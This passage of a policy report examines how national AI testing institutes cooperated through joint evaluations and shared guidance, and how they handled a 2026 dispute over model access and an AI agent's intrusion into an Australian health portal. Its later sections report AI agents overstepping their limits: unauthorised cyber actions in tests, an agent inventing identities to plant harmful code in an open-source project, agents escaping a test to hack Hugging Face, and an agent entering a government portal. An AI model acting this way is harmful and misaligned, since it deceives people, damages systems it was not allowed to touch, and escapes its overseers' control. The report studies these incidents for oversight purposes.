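Faulty tasks were the clearest source of wasted effort. One Intercode task required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach from the test environment, and both agents failed all ten attempts. Another task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of such technical problems in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a more capable agent might have worked around many of them. One person checking the tasks beforehand could have saved all three institutes some of this effort.

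The joint exercises show that institutes can coordinate without a bilateral agreement. The United States and Singapore compared code and logs in the pilot, and Singapore and Japan led the multilingual tests together, though neither pair has a known bilateral agreement. However, the exercises used public models and benchmarks, which involve few secrets, so they provide little evidence about whether the same institutes could share an unreleased model. They also cannot show how much the institutes' other work overlaps, because joint work is coordinated by definition.

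### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. The table summarises the main roles. The report on the pilot names only the three leaders, so the other members' roles in that exercise are unknown.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
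| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on the cyber security analysis | Took no part |
| Japan | Unknown | Led and ran models | Translated and marked |
| Australia | Unknown | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Unknown | Supplied a benchmark and marked | Supplied tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Unknown | Translated and marked | Ran models |
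| EU AI Office | Unknown | Commented on the cyber security analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Unknown | Translated and marked | Translated and marked |
| Kenya | Unknown | Marked | Wrote tasks, translated and marked |

Participation was therefore uneven in a multilateral body too. National wealth does not fully explain this, because Canada is rich and has no record of running a model either. The number of agreements also seems a poor guide to an institute's role in joint tests. Singapore has half as many agreements as the United Kingdom but led just as many exercises. Kenya, with no known agreement, contributed more to the design of the tests than Canada did.

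Adan and colleagues caution that in the reports, leaders may have described their own work more fully than that of others, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages. But Kenya's case suggests a practical obstacle. According to Adan and colleagues, its institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. Singapore ran Kenya's ten tasks on its own platform and analysed them within its own framework. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

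The American institute's role had shrunk by the third exercise. Its representatives attended the July 2025 meeting where the Network published the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but they took no part in the exercise itself. The three institutes that ran the cyber security tests still used an American version of Cybench, which they could do without an agreement or a secretariat because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had made it public.

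### What a secretariat might have changed

A secretariat would probably not have prevented the error in the pilot, because the three institutes had not yet compared their methods and no one knew which settings a common protocol needed to specify. The institutes found the error by exchanging code, and then agreed on common settings for the next exercise within three months. Singapore and the United Kingdom led parts of every exercise, so the same teams could carry lessons from one to the next. That continuity depended on both institutes staying involved.

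A small office could help prevent faulty tasks and inconsistent translations by maintaining a checked library of tasks, translations and known faults. In the July exercise, some teams translated a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed to complete it, which occasionally made the tool fail. The office would still need native speakers from the institutes to mark the answers.

A secretariat might have given Kenya a larger role, depending on the secretariat's budget. If it paid for computing power, any member could run its own tests, but if it only arranged meetings, the division of work would stay the same. Singapore could also have offered Kenya direct use of its platform without creating a new body.

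The participants wrote the reports on their own work and withheld which model got which score. An independent office might have reported the results more openly, but if its staff answered to the same ten members, they might also have had to withhold the models' names.

The members have turned some of these lessons into common principles without a secretariat. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that testers should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and consider different languages. The members did not settle how much information to share about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible a common reporting template should be. Best-practice guidance followed in July 2026.

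These principles may reflect some members' views more than others'. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the consensus reflects many of the American centre's efforts and that the centre will keep advocating for American interests in the Network. A secretariat could give smaller members more help preparing their own proposals, but it could not stop a large member from arriving with a finished draft.

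The most obvious task for permanent staff would be to keep the exercises going. The Network published three in nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no fourth by October 2026. The members may have decided that written guidance was a better use of their time, or they may not have had people to spare for another round.

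## How the Network has worked without a permanent secretariat

Between November 2024 and July 2026, the Network met six times, published three joint tests and completed its first guidance for testers, without a budget or staff of its own. This evidence comes from a multilateral forum rather than from pairs of institutes, but it helps show which jobs a coordinator and volunteers can do and which they tend to drop.

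### Who has run the Network

The American institute was the Network's first chair, as NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* announced in November 2024. The members had not yet decided how to govern the Network or how often to meet, and planned to discuss both at the launch. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as helping to shape rigorous measurement of AI, and mentions no staff, budget or secretariat. Neither government appears to have published how many people it assigned to the work.

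No member seems to have hosted a secretariat, but several have done parts of a secretariat's job. Two American departments organised the launch, and the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting at which the United Kingdom took over. The British institute publishes news of the meetings. Singapore's institute keeps the guidance and several test reports on its website, and other documents are on British, American, Canadian and Australian government sites.

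Each institute also spends staff time coordinating with the others. The Japanese institute (J-AISI) had six teams in March 2026, and its status report lists some form of international coordination among the duties of five. A secretariat might take over the scheduling and paperwork, but much of the coordination is technical, and the Japanese testers would still have to do that work themselves.

The members knew a secretariat was an option because *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a paper from the think tank IAPS, had raised the question before the launch.

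### Five months without a chair

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute and chaired the Network, resigned after President Trump took office in January 2025. The United States remained the chair country but did not fill the seat, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a Korean trade report. THE AI gives the wrong month for the Paris summit, but its account of the vacancy is supported by a slide presentation from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, which lists the leadership as undecided from the summit in February until July. That month, at a meeting in Vancouver, the members chose Oliver Ilott, director of the British institute, to take over in November.

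The vacancy did not visibly slow the joint work. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the third joint testing exercise during those months, and Australia and Canada led the preparation of a research agenda on AI-generated content. The members went about five months without meeting, but they had also gone about that long before the San Diego and Seoul meetings.

The work probably continued because it had never depended on the chair. At the launch, the members divided it into three tracks: synthetic content, testing and risk assessment. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office coordinated a statement on risk assessment with the United Kingdom. The institutes leading each track had their own staff and could carry on without instructions from Washington.

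By the time the United Kingdom took over the role, its government was calling it "Network Coordinator" instead of chair, and the British institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. The role therefore seems to belong to the institute rather than to its director, which makes another vacancy less likely. It still depends on the British government's willingness to fund the work.

| Meeting | Held alongside | Main results |
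|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | No other event | Mission statement, pilot test, statement on risk assessment, research pledges |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Second joint test; directors discussed the need for a new chair |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content, choice of a British chair |
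| San Diego, December 2025 | NeurIPS, another machine learning conference | New name, British coordination, talks on good practice in testing |
| India, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Consensus document, published days before the summit; directors discussed how to run the Network |
| Seoul, July 2026 | ICML | First guidance, three essays on open questions |

Meetings held beside a conference or summit take less work to organise, because many of the people who need to attend are already there. But this also means that other organisations set the dates. An institute that discovered a dangerous flaw between meetings could not wait for the next one to tell the others, so it would need another channel.

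Not every member attends every meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members with representatives in Vancouver. Kenya was not on the list, although Kenyan staff had contributed to the exercise that the Network published there. Kenya may have joined remotely, or the list may be incomplete. None of the public documents names Kenya as a track leader.

### The change of name

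The Network's name became a problem after its two leading members dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names in 2025. Choonsik Yoo's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (2025) reported that the head of the South Korean institute, speaking before the Vancouver meeting, acknowledged speculation about the Network's direction. At the meeting, the Americans proposed replacing "safety" with "standards" and the British proposed "security", each matching their own institute's new name. THE AI reported that Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. The members still agreed to continue their joint research, according to Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025).

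Five months later, in San Diego, the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The three countries that had defended "safety" lost the word, though the new name looks like a compromise because it contains neither the American nor the British word. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) report on a draft document they obtained, which explained the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

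The new focus is narrower than the old one. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised research into risks, better testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and help for countries at every level of development. The British notice of December 2025 covers measurement and evaluation, and gives public trust, adoption of AI, jobs and business growth as the reasons for them. It does not mention risk, help for countries outside the Network or synthetic content.

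A press notice is a poor guide to what technical staff do, and some of the old subjects returned within months. The consensus document of February 2026 calls for testers to consider different languages and cultures, and the members discussed whether tests should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm. The Network did not abandon the study of risk, but its name would no longer discourage a government from dropping the subject.

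American politics explain much of the change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST said the American centre takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Network focused on measurement fits that purpose more easily than one focused on safety, so the new name may have helped keep the United States in the Network.

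A secretariat could not have blocked a name that the Network's members wanted, but with a budget and tasks fixed for several years, it might have kept older projects going while the members argued. *Safer together* lists shifting priorities as a risk of a rotating secretariat, and the Network's priorities have also shifted without any secretariat.

### The consensus of February 2026

The members took about ten weeks to turn their discussions in San Diego into a short public document. The document, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 12 February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions.

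Most of the agreed points are about how to run a test properly and report it honestly. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, and whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, since a test of one can mislead about the other. If they ran several tests, they should describe each separately and state the main findings in language a policymaker can follow. The other points, on repeatable methods, uncertainty and checks for faults, repeat lessons from the joint exercises.

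It would be hard to find a competent tester who disagreed with any of this. The open questions are more useful because they show where agreement ended:

- whether tests should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm;
- what to test first when money, staff and time are short;
- which results and methods to publish, and which to withhold;
- how flexible a standard reporting template should be;
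- how to test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it.

Some of the consensus dated from 2024, when the same ten members agreed in their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible and have four other qualities. The February 2026 document calls for transparent and reproducible tests without mentioning the earlier statement. It does add something, because testing is narrower than risk assessment. Still, a permanent staff would probably have started from the 2024 statement, and the members might have begun discussing their disagreements sooner.

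### The guidance of July 2026

In February, the United Kingdom promised to lead the drafting of fuller guidance "later this year". The Network had completed it by its meeting in Seoul, held alongside the ICML conference of 6 to 11 July. That was about five months after the consensus document, seven months after the talks in San Diego, and almost 20 months after members first promised, in November 2024, to work on common best practices for testing.

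The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models independently of the developer. It covers tests that a program scores, often with another language model as the judge. It describes the steps in order, from choosing an objective and a suitable existing benchmark to running the test and looking for errors. For example, a tester who wants to compare the strongest models should avoid a benchmark on which they all score near the top, and should consider whether the questions appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

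Two of the guidance's recommendations address problems found in the joint exercises. Llama's reading comprehension scores had varied widely with the prompt. The guidance recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Machine judges had also missed many unacceptable answers, so the guidance recommends comparing a judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. The guidance therefore drew on the members' experience, even though no central office had collected it.

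The guidance does not cover how to build a new test, how to test safeguards or agents, how to estimate a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, or how to measure whether a model helps people do something harmful. The Network had already run joint exercises on safeguards and agents, so the guidance leaves out much of what its members had learned. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which was the only example of shared guidance in the members' mission statement.

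The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, which is reasonable. But the omitted subjects matter more to governments worried about the most capable models. The members said they might cover these subjects later, and they plan to turn to agents next.

### The American draft and the Network's guidance

The American centre had already released a draft on nearly the same subject, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests and was open for public comment in February 2026. The Network's guidance openly builds on that draft, taking three principles for test design from it (comparable results, realistic conditions and control of costs) and referring readers to it for more detail on objectives, benchmarks and agents. The guidance adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on capability elicitation, which means finding the prompts and settings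 that bring out what a model can do.

Whether the second text duplicates the first depends on what it adds. The drafters used the American document, so any overlap was deliberate. The ten governments may also prefer a text they wrote together to one issued by a single country. But they spent months on a subject that already had a usable draft. They could have endorsed that draft with a short supplement and spent the time on agents or safeguards.

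The arrangement also lets the United States influence the common text without doing the work of coordination. A secretariat could reduce this advantage by writing the first draft itself, but it would need technical experts as well as administrators.

### How the members divided the open questions

In July 2026, three institutes each published an essay on a different question from February's list. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the authors and subjects were:

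| Institute | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | How should evaluators test AI systems? | Identify the relevant risks, build realistic conditions, examine how a system reaches a result as well as the result, and combine programs, language models and people as markers |
| Canada | What information should evaluators share? | Publish the purpose and method, but withhold sensitive material such as test questions on weapons or cyber-attack and details of successful jailbreaks |
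| France | What should evaluators put first when resources are limited? | Decide which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something |

No two institutes wrote about the same question, which counts against the claim that overlap is unavoidable without a secretariat. A published list of questions and some communication among the members were apparently enough to prevent overlap. The members had already divided larger tasks in the same way in their work on synthetic content and the joint tests.

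The example is limited evidence because an essay takes much less work than a test of a new model and needs no secret material. No institute had to give up a project it wanted to keep. The public record also does not show whether the coordinator assigned the subjects or the authors chose them. A stronger example would be a case in which two institutes both wanted to test the same unreleased model for cyber-attack capabilities, and one let the other run the test and used its results.

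Volunteers also choose what interests them. In July nobody wrote about the two remaining questions on the list, risk models and reporting templates. Templates may matter most for avoiding repeated work, because an institute can rely on another's test only if the report contains the details it needs. A secretariat could have assigned both subjects or written about them itself. The members may also have postponed them on purpose, since discussing risk models would have reopened the argument about how far the Network should concern itself with harm.

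### Overlap among tools and guides

The institutes' testing tools are the most likely to overlap. The British institute has Inspect and Singapore has Moonshot, and both come with many public benchmarks installed. Japan released an open-source testing environment in September 2025, and the head of the South Korean institute told THE AI that his staff were also developing tools and datasets.

Some of this variety is useful. The Japanese tool applies J-AISI's own guides for businesses that lack the expertise to apply them themselves, and Korean testers need material in Korean. J-AISI also expected the tool to help Japan explain its position more concretely in talks with other institutes. A government that wants its own tool for that purpose will build one even if it knows two others exist, so a central list of tools would not prevent the repetition. A common format for tests and results would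 at least let institutes exchange their work.

The number of guides has also grown. The Japanese institute (J-AISI) publishes guides on evaluation and red-teaming, and Singapore has a starter kit for testing applications. J-AISI remarked that countries and international bodies release new reports almost every month. It has responded with "crosswalks", which match the provisions of one document with those of another, and it was preparing a standard method for making them. One institute's crosswalks can make the problem easier for everybody, but checking which guides agree has become a separate task.

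*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) makes a similar complaint from outside the Network. Finlay praised the Network as one of the most tangible results of the AI summits, but said several large reports on AI safety had been "largely moving in isolation". Her examples were a British-funded report, a Singaporean statement of research priorities and a report from the global South. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, and was helping to lead a United Nations session on the subject, so she had a stake in closer coordination. None of her examples is a Network document, and a secretariat for ten members would have had no authority over them.

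### Work that lapsed, and money that may have

The Network has been less reliable at following up. At the launch it planned a roadmap for aligning risk assessments, and it hoped to share principles on synthetic content at the Paris summit three months later. The research agenda on AI-generated content came out in July 2025. But members included neither the roadmap nor the principles in the results they announced in Vancouver, and the notices about San Diego and Seoul mention none of the three original tracks. The risk-assessment track seems to have lapsed after its first statement, unless the members continued it in private. The Network has not published a joint test since July 2025.

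This fits the theoretical prediction that follow-up between meetings is the first thing a group without staff will neglect. It fits equally well with the members having changed their minds. The American government lost interest in safety, and synthetic content may have seemed less urgent than agents. A secretariat would help if members had forgotten the work, but it could do little if they no longer wanted it done.

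Much of the money pledged at the launch depended on individual members. Governments and philanthropic funders promised just over $11 million, counting one year of the Australian and Korean contributions. The money was for research on synthetic content, not for running the Network.

| Source | Pledge counted in the total |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
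| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million |

USAID was to provide about a third of the total, which it planned to spend on safe and responsible AI in its partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025, and the Network's later announcements contain nothing about the pledge. If the money disappeared, the countries with the fewest testers probably lost the most. A fund held by a secretariat would have been safer only if the American government had paid in before it changed its policy.

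The coordinator's other commitments also affect what it can do for the group. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister told Parliament that the institute works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners to share information on AI capabilities that affect national security. Its staff may therefore discuss methods with all nine other members but dangerous findings with only a few of them.

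## Two cases from 2026: access to models and warning of incidents

The Network's members have mostly worked together on public models, which gave governments little reason to object. Two events in 2026 tested coordination under harder conditions. In September, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. That same month, the Australian government disclosed that an AI agent had entered one of its health portals in June, more than two months before the government learned of it.

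Two cases can show how a failure happens, but not how often. Both became news because something went wrong, and the press seldom reports when an institute gets a model on time or quietly passes on a warning.

### The dispute over British access

Until September, the British institute usually had early access to Anthropic's models. In June, Anthropic introduced Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted organisations. Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards before launch (Quartz, 2026). A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both models, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

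On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. The Financial Times reported the following week that the company had not given the model to the British institute, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. According to The Indian Express's summary of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model.

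The institute had not lost access to every American model. De Zoete pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the same in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 28 September, UK AISI published a finding that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.)

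Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. According to CNA, Politico had two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in a story that Business Standard carried. On the record, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the American government and both companies.

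The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The newspaper credited lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

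Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His statement therefore does not establish that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing new models, or that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The official record confirms one missing model and later tests of others. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed officials, and for its reversal mainly from one newspaper.

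### Why the institute missed Mythos 5.1

The American request is the most likely explanation, though no one has said publicly when the White House first made it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to foreign partners. The senior official told Politico that American review came first because the developers were American companies, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

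The test of GPT-6 Astra was not necessarily an exception to that policy. The official described an order of testing, not a ban, and American testers may have finished with Astra before the British institute received it. Alternatively, the White House may have applied the policy loosely, or OpenAI may not have followed it.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that the restriction to American organisations cannot fully explain Anthropic's decision, because the same restriction had applied to Mythos 5 and the British institute had still tested it. Her article suggests another possible reason for Anthropic's caution, a cyber security test in which the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities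 to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.

Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. It withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from every organisation outside the United States and, according to the Financial Times, gave it to American bodies similar to the British institute. That pattern fits a rule about location better than a reluctance to use the same testers after one institute's test.

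The institute lost the chance to influence the model before launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings. An institute can still find faults after release, but users may already have encountered them. The British testers could study Fable 5.1, which was generally available and has the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cyber security and biology work for which Anthropic offers Mythos.

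If Politico's account is right, this was a jurisdictional conflict, because one government sought access and another obstructed it. There would have been no such conflict if the explanation had been Anthropic's own reluctance. British officials saw it as a jurisdictional conflict even before Politico's report. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in the United Kingdom that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

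### Three legal positions

The British institute has no legal right to see a model, so a developer can refuse it access without breaking British law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records.

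American testing is also formally voluntary. The American institute reviews models under agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary preview of certain models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the American government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. A British tester therefore may not know whether the American government would see an upcoming model first.

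The American government also has much stronger powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

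After those 18 days, a developer had good reason to take an informal request from the White House seriously. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, relayed Politico's description of the two companies' choice between keeping their models from the British institute and risking the White House's displeasure. The institute could offer them useful test results and a good reputation, but could not protect them from an export control.

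Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has had its own legal power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in the European Union. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
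|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary preview | The AI Act |
| If a developer refuses | The institute can only persuade | The government can use export controls or other pressure | The AI Office can demand access, and the developer risks a fine |
| Main limit | Depends on goodwill | Weaker hold on companies based elsewhere | Depends on the model being on the EU market |

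British and American requests for testing time can conflict even if neither government objects to the other's tests. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and the American review takes 21 days and the British one 14. Both can finish before the release if they run at the same time, but if the British review starts after the American one ends, they take 35 days in total. The developer must then either delay the launch by five days or give the British testers only nine days. A company facing competition will probably shorten the British review.

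A conflict between American and European law could be harder to resolve. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order while the AI Office was demanding access to the same model, the developer could not let European officials use it without breaking American law. The developer might have to withdraw the model from the EU market. No such case is publicly known, and the June order expired before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

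European law would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because a model that only American organisations can use may not be on the EU market at all. The Bletchley statement on testing has the same gap, since it recognises a government's responsibility to protect its citizens where a model is deployed, and Anthropic had not deployed Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The American government could reasonably have argued that Britain had little claim to test it. That argument is weakened by the fact that an AI agent can reach a computer in a country where nobody is allowed to use the model.

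### What an agreement or a secretariat could have changed

The British–American memorandum of 2024 did not prevent the dispute, and its published terms gave the British institute no right to American models. But the two institutes continued their technical cooperation even as the American government tightened its control over access to American models. In July, they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to a letter to the Commerce Department by the American congressman Khanna (2026).

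One reason is that the institutes' agreement does not bind the offices that control access. The Commerce Department issued the June order, and the National Cyber Director's office reportedly made the September request. In August, five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration which agencies decided on access to models, and by what standards. They listed the American institute among at least seven bodies that might have a role. If senators could not tell which agency was responsible, a foreign institute could not be sure its American partner had any say.

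A secretariat could have made it easier to let both governments test. According to Politico, the White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. The secretariat's staff could have drafted rules for that situation, such as a minimum period for American review, a fixed date for passing the model on, and security requirements for the computers that hold it. They could also have recorded each refusal, so members would know whether Mythos 5.1 was an isolated case.

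These rules would have needed American agreement. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the week of the Politico report, so his administration might have ignored or resented a secretariat's objection. The other nine members could have protested jointly without a secretariat, and their protest would have carried more weight than a letter from its staff.

British ministers, by contrast, apparently obtained a reversal within 17 days of Politico's report. This supports the case for bilateral relations, but the ministers succeeded through political access, and the memorandum seems to have played no part. Kenya or Singapore might not have been able to do the same. The reported concession applied only to the British institute, so it may have made participation more uneven.

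The arrangement may not last either. Asked how durable it was, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the British institute's expertise in making frontier models safe. The more they rely on it for tests they cannot run themselves, the more they could lose from a single American decision. A secretariat would face the same risk if it depended on members to supply the models.

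The British institute received Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, and there is one confirmed refusal. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because nobody has published a full list of the models the institute requested. But they show that a voluntary system can work for months and then fail for a particular model, without any change in the agreement between the institutes.

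### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 23 September. Business Standard called it one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own initiative.

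The agent seems to have been undergoing a test, since Mint listed the portal among systems that AI models had reportedly targeted during testing. Australia was therefore exposed to an agent that its institute probably had no chance to examine and that its citizens may not have been able to use. This exposure is the practical objection to a rule that gives a country a claim only over models deployed on its territory.

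OpenAI's message to the government came 72 to 101 days after the intrusion. The table divides the delay into stages. The lengths of the first two stages are ranges because only the months of the intrusion and its discovery are known.

| Stage | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery of it | 32 to 91 days | OpenAI or the portal's operators, through better monitoring |
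| From the discovery to OpenAI's message to the government | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI |
| From the message to public disclosure | 13 days | The Australian government |

During the first stage, apparently no one who could have sent a warning knew of the intrusion, so the institutes had no information to exchange, whatever form their cooperation took. The second stage is more troubling because OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. The company may have needed time to establish what its agent had done, since a false alarm would also have done harm. This would justify a delay of ten days more easily than one of 40.

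A warning could also have reached Canberra through OpenAI's agreement with the American institute. If the company had told the institute in August, American officials could have alerted Canberra. CNA and Business Standard each cover the intrusion in one sentence and mention no such exchange, so it is unclear from their coverage whether Canberra received a warning before 10 September through an institute, an intelligence channel or another bilateral contact.

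Australia's agreements with Canada and the United Kingdom predated the intrusion. But the Canadian memorandum permits the partners to share information without requiring it, and the published summary of the British agreement mentions no duty to warn. Neither agreement could have compelled OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. The United States, where OpenAI is based, had no known agreement with Australia on AI testing, although the two countries exchange intelligence through Five Eyes.

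Parliament was also unsure how Britain would learn of incidents. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan about a separate attack in July, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her questions came six days before OpenAI told Australia about the portal.

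A legal duty to report incidents would address a company's silence more directly than a bilateral agreement or a secretariat would. The AI Act already contains such a duty, though it may not cover an agent that is still in testing. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. But a report to Brussels or Washington would help Australia only if officials in those capitals passed it on, which depends on how governments coordinate.

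### How far a warning would have travelled

Once the Australian government knew of the intrusion, other countries had an interest in hearing about it quickly, because the same agent, or one like it, might have entered their systems too. If Australia had relied only on the nine known agreements, it could have warned Canada and the United Kingdom directly. The warning would have had to pass through one intermediary to reach the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and through two to reach Japan and the European Union. It would not have reached France or Kenya.

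Each intermediary adds a delay and a chance of refusal. Warnings can reach the European Union only through both the United Kingdom and Singapore. If each forwarded four out of five warnings, the AI Office would receive 64% of all warnings (0.8 × 0.8). Confidentiality terms could have delayed the warning further.

Australia did not have to use this chain, because its officials could have written to all nine other members of the Network at once. That requires a list of addresses but no permanent staff. The existence of this option does not show whether they used it before the public disclosure.

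A secretariat with staff on call could have made such a message more useful by confirming that every member had received it, collecting reports of similar intrusions and asking OpenAI technical questions on behalf of all ten. A company that discovers an intrusion abroad would also have one place to report it. This would matter most for countries whose governments have few contacts at AI companies. It would have mattered less for Australia, because OpenAI eventually reached the right government by itself.

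There are also reasons not to warn everyone at once. A detailed notice could help criminals until the portal's operators repaired it, and the Australian government may have used the 13 days before its disclosure to investigate and close the gap. The brief notice Thurnherr suggested for break-ins at AI companies would have suited this case too, since members needed to know only what type of system to check.

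An institute can give another kind of warning, based on its own tests. The British institute published an account of the unauthorised actions it saw in its cyber security test, so other governments could learn without an agreement that agents might attack real targets. Such a finding could have given Australian officials a reason to check their portal, though it would not have revealed that someone had entered it. An institute needs early access to a model to produce these findings before the model is in wide use, and for American models that access can depend on the White House.

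## Securities and tax authorities that moved beyond bilateral agreements

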